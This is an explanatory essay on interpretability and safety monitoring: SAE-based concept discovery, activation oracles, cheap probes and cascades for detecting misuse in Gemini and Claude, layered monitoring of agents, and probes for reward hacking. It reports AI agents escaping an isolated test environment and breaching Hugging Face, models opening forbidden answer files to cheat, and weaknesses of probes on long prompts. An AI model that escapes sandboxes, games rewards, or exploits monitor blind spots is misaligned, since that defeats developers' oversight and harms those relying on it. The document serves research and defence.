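A concept bottleneck normally begins with a list of concepts that seem relevant to the task, but the model may not represent all of them in a detectable form. *Discover-then-Name*, by Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, reverses the order by first training an SAE, without labels, on the image activations of CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space.

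CLIP makes the latents unusually easy to name, because the method can compare each latent's decoder direction with CLIP's embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words and use the closest word as the name. Finally, the method trains a sparse linear probe on the named latents for each classification task. In one example, the latents "colourful", "spheres" and "fence" led the probe to classify an image as a ball pit.

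In a user study, people found these latents more consistent in meaning than CLIP's own neurons. Latents whose directions weren't close to any word did poorly, so users should probably ignore their names. The method doesn't carry over directly to language models, because their mid-layer activations don't share a space with word embeddings in this way.

Only the last step needs labels, and the same dictionary was used for four image datasets. This approach keeps more of the benefit of discovery than building a dictionary around chosen concepts. But the probe can use only what the SAE found. In the tests on text, probes limited to a short list of latents usually did somewhat worse than probes on raw activations, so the main reason to limit them is to get a classifier that people can read.

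### Models that answer questions about activations

All of these methods score each concept. In 2024, Pan and others proposed a more flexible approach called LatentQA, in which a language model receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary text. They trained the answering model on examples with known answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses a much wider range of training questions, in the hope that the model can answer almost anything.

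An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and the researcher inserts one activation at each placeholder. Training adjusts small additions to the oracle's weights until its answers match the known answers.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes three kinds of training data: questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification questions, and exercises in predicting the surrounding text. The last kind needs no human labels because the text supplies the answer. Training an oracle for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters took about a million examples and 36 hours on one high-end chip. Training a probe takes much less, but an oracle, like an SAE, only has to be trained once for each model.

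In AuditBench, the investigator found one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation more often with an oracle than with SAE latents, but slightly less often than with two tools that only prompted the model.

A negative answer from an activation oracle is hard to interpret because the concept may be absent from the activation, or the oracle may be unable to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes these two cases and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A linear probe on the same activations could tell a blind spot from a real absence, but training the probe requires labels for the concept.

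Positive answers can also be unreliable. For questions about system prompts, the known answers come from the prompt, so an oracle may learn to report what the model was told rather than what it believes. Deception probes whose labels are based on the instructions have the same weakness. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it can fill gaps with plausible guesses, as the verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder does.

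The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then repeats the question with the options swapped, in case the oracle favours the one it read last. Each time, the researchers subtract the oracle's score for "deployment" from its score for "evaluation". In an invented example where the results are 1.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, the average, 0.5, is the evidence about the model. The effect of the order is half the difference between the two results, or 1.0, which is twice as large.

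Ordinary bugs can also go unnoticed, because an oracle gives fluent answers even when it receives the wrong activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports that the original code for collecting activations from several layers was off by one position. The error matters most for activations from the last tokens of long inputs.

For a specific question, such as whether a model represents its situation as a test, a probe built from contrasting prompts would take less compute and be easier to check than an oracle, which has to run a whole language model for each question. Oracles are more useful when a question comes up during an investigation and nobody has examples to train a probe with. But the investigator still has to think of the question, so an oracle is less useful for finding unsuspected problems than a method that produces descriptions without needing a question.

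## Where each kind is used, and what laboratories have chosen

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders take too much computation to run on every request. Large developers therefore use probes to monitor live traffic. An audit before a model's release covers far fewer conversations, so developers can also use slower methods that might reveal something unexpected.

### Why a probe is cheap

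A company could check every request by having a second language model read it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe costs much less because it uses activations that the first model already computes to answer the request.

A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 9 billion. Running the full encoder of an SAE with 131,072 latents takes about 470 million, or 5 per cent as many as the model. But a classifier that uses 20 latents of a JumpReLU SAE needs only those 20 rows of the encoder, so it needs hardly more computation than a linear probe. SAE probes usually detect a known concept less well than linear probes do, which is a stronger argument against them than the extra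 computation.

Only someone with access to a model's activations can add a probe, which rules out most customers of closed models. A new version of the model also needs a new probe, although the developer can reuse the labelled examples.

### False alarms and cascades

Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a probe catches 95 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. A million requests would include 100 malicious ones, of which the probe catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The ratio of false alarms to true ones is

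$$\frac{0.9999 \times 0.01}{0.0001 \times 0.95} \approx 105$$

Blocking every flagged request would therefore inconvenience about 105 innocent users for each malicious one. A cascade deals with this by sending the flagged requests to a larger model for a second check. Its average cost per request is

$$C = c_{\text{probe}} + q\,c_{\text{model}}$$

where $q$ is the share of requests that the larger model checks. Here $q$ is about 1 per cent, so the cascade costs about a hundredth as much as having the larger model check everything.

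If the larger model confirms 95 per cent of the malicious requests it receives and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the harmless ones, about 90 true alarms and 200 false ones remain. This is a large improvement, but the estimate assumes that the larger model is as accurate on flagged requests as on ordinary ones. The harmless requests that a probe flags tend to look malicious. If the larger model wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of them, there would still be about 22 false alarms for each true one.

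### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests resemble ordinary programming questions and, even more closely, legitimate security questions, such as a student asking how a famous breach worked or a programmer asking to have code checked for weaknesses.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts as long as Gemini could accept. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long malicious prompts by adding a short harmful request to a large amount of code, at the start, at the end or just before the last block.

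The table gives error rates in per cent. The weighted error also covers several other test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |
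| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 2.53 |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, given a prompt | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 3.71 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| Linear probe, mean of tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
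| Linear probe, running average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |

The linear probe that averaged its token scores missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. Attention pooling gives more weight to suspicious tokens, but a large enough number of ordinary tokens can still outweigh them. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each score 3 and have 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, which scores −1. With 950 ordinary tokens, the weighted average is 2.93. With 900,000, it is −0.79.

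Using the highest score instead avoids this but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.01 per cent of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 8.6 per cent. The MultiMax probe, which adds up the highest scores from several learned directions, had a similar problem.

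The probe with a running average follows a 2025 proposal by Cunningham, Peng and others. At each token, it averages the new score with the previous running average and keeps the highest result. It caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The researchers chose the rolling attention probe for further experiments. It takes a weighted average of the token scores in every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, which makes one stray token less likely to cause an alarm. With equal weights, a single token scoring 3 among neighbours scoring −1 gives an average of −0.6, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 3, give an average of 3.

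Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, partly because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically writes and improves programs, found a probe about as good as the rolling one. The probe's design mattered far more than its random starting point. Choosing the best of 100 starting points typically lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, while replacing the averaged linear probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9.

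Kramár and colleagues say in places that their best probes beat the language models, but in their main results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have slightly lower weighted errors. The probes' advantage is their cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, even Flash's false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent on short prompts would produce about 33 false alarms for each true one.

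In the team's cascade, the larger model, Flash, checks only prompts with intermediate probe scores. Prompts with very low scores pass and those with very high scores count as malicious, both without a second check. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting also did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, which would mean sending roughly 2 per cent of prompts to Flash if they were of typical length.

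The uncertainty ranges overlap a lot, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, presumably because Flash sometimes misclassifies prompts that the probe classifies correctly with high confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro costs more than Flash and performed worse as the second stage at every level of spending.

These findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The team deliberately made its test sets different from the training data, so the error rates may not match those on live traffic. Probes and language-model classifiers are still vulnerable to deliberate evasion.

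### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with "constitutional classifiers", which use a written set of rules to learn to recognise forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a linear probe as the first stage of such a system. The probe scores the exchange between the user and Claude, using activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects.

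The probe's labels come from a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, which gives each training exchange a probability instead of a plain yes or no. The probe therefore learns to imitate a classifier that takes much more compute to run, probably including some of its mistakes. Training on more than a quarter of the available examples didn't help. The probe alone performed nearly as well as separate classifier models, including one based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

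The probe's score determines which exchanges go to a second, small classifier. The system then averages the two scores, whereas in Google's cascade the larger model's answer replaces the probe's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the average is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. Averaging helps if the two tend to make different mistakes, which is plausible here because the probe uses Claude's activations and the classifier uses the text.

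Anthropic set the threshold so that the system refused 0.1 per cent of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. If the system caught 95 per cent of malicious requests and one request in 10,000 were malicious, it would make about ten false refusals for each correct one. That is far fewer than 105, but it could still annoy many users of a popular service.

Most of these production systems use raw activations. Rakuten's filter for personal details instead classifies SAE latents, which had worked better than raw activations on real messages.

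### Monitoring agents

Developers also monitor their own models, especially agents that work for hours with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors for misaligned behaviour during that test. It has since greatly expanded them, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose first layer is activation probes.

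Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes how the layers work. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if this causes more false alarms. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent that can read the whole history and run code. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

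OpenAI is still testing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. It therefore also sends the second layer a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes don't flag. This could take a lot of computation. In the earlier example, where the probe flagged about 10,000 requests in a million, the random sample would add nearly 50,000. It would contain only about one in 20 of the malicious requests that the probe missed, so it is more useful for estimating how many the probes miss than for catching any particular one.

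OpenAI uses the random sample to cover anything nobody thought to train a probe for. An SAE could in principle do a similar job, but OpenAI uses a language model that reads the transcript. This choice is consistent with the AuditBench results, in which text-based tools found hidden behaviours more often than SAEs did.

OpenAI also replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the July incident with its current monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In September, the monitors took 15 minutes to detect a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no independent validation has been published. Neither case shows how much the probes contributed compared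 with the monitors' later layers.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to a narrower problem, reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, such as stealing the answers or exploiting a bug in the grading. Goodfire studied three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of agent tasks, and reported reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts.

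Those rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory after being told not to, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. A model could do either of the last two without cheating.

Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference in means on simple, artificial coding examples. To check its meaning, they looked for internet passages that activated it strongly. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image model that hid information it would need later.

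The passages suggest that the direction represents something more general than a quirk of the coding examples. It may also cause false alarms, because it responds to text about cheating as well as to cheating itself. "Know" in the title is therefore a strong word for what Goodfire found.

According to Goodfire, its probes caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data. As with the Rakuten results, an independent test would be useful. False alarms should be less of a problem here than in the search for rare malicious users. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, a detector that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest produces 95 true alarms for each false one.

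A developer could use the alarms to stop a training run or repair a task that can't be solved honestly. In November 2026, Goodfire used probes in the training itself. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment in which models solved maths puzzles with access to a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire instead penalised them when a probe detected cheating, and says this sharply reduces their tendency to cheat.

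Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest ones. A probe also provides weaker evidence after it has been used in training, because the training might have lowered the probe's score without stopping the cheating. Developers would need a separate test that was not used in training.

### Audits before release

Before releasing a model, developers study how it behaves and publish some of the results in a system card. They can use much more computation on each transcript than in monitoring, but the amount is still limited. Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. Describing 50 tokens (words or word pieces) from each with a natural language autoencoder, at 200 tokens per description, would require generating nearly 5 trillion tokens.

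Anthropic has chosen its tools to suit the question. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it used steering to suppress a concept it had named in advance, awareness of being tested. With Claude Opus 4.6, it used natural language autoencoders to investigate answers in the wrong language, partly because nobody knew what caused them.

OpenAI's audits and monitoring partly overlap. According to Diario TI, OpenAI now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Astra's system card also has a section on how well its behaviour can be monitored under adversarial conditions. Goodfire cites that section as evidence that newer models are better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought. If so, methods that use activations, both targeted and untargeted, will become more important in audits.

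### DeepMind's change of direction

In March 2025, the DeepMind interpretability team cut back its research on SAEs when it published the disappointing results on harmful intent. In December, it described a broader change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now wanted to work directly on problems that suited its skills and mattered for the safe development of AGI (AI with abilities as general as a person's).

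The team measures its progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models as stand-ins for goals they can't yet test directly. One example is detecting harmful intent in prompts that use new jailbreaks. For each task, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing something more complicated only if these fail.

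In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports the change by citing Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. He had also become more pessimistic about the original goal. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, because he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

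The DeepMind strategy still allows research driven by curiosity. For such research, the team recommends choosing a setting that is likely to be useful, limiting the time spent exploring, and then testing the result on a proxy task. That task could be finding hidden behaviours, as in AuditBench, so the strategy wouldn't exclude SAEs if they did this well. For the field as a whole, the team argues only that more researchers should take this approach than do now.

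### The case for open-ended research

Critics object that requiring an early practical result could exclude the most valuable research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how a major breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have foreseen how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. The commenter thinks they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

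The argument gives a good reason to fund some research without a clear application. But it doesn't help much in choosing between projects, because people remember Newton but not the curious researchers who found nothing important. It also doesn't establish that SAEs are the right tool for such research, since someone could accept everything the commenter says and still prefer to study neurons.

thezvi considers Nick Cammarata's work an important update that should make some useful tasks easier, but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved.

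The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. So at least one large developer that relies on probes for monitoring is also interested in untargeted research. This interest is little evidence that the research is right, but it suggests that the two approaches can serve different purposes.

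*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes another criticism, about how the pragmatic approach measures success. It accepts that the approach is attractive when safety problems are urgent and pure research is slow to produce results, but objects to the compromise of still using tools such as probes, SAEs and activation oracles while judging them by a chosen practical measure.

Kumar's deception probe gives some reason to worry about such measures. It scored almost perfectly on real lies, which would look like a clear success on a proxy task, even though it was evidently responding to the prompt. DeepMind's supporters could reasonably reply that this calls for better proxy tasks, and Kumar did expose the problem with an ordinary test. But someone has to suspect a flaw before they can design a test for it, and an SAE led DeepMind's team to the question marks in the harmful-intent data.
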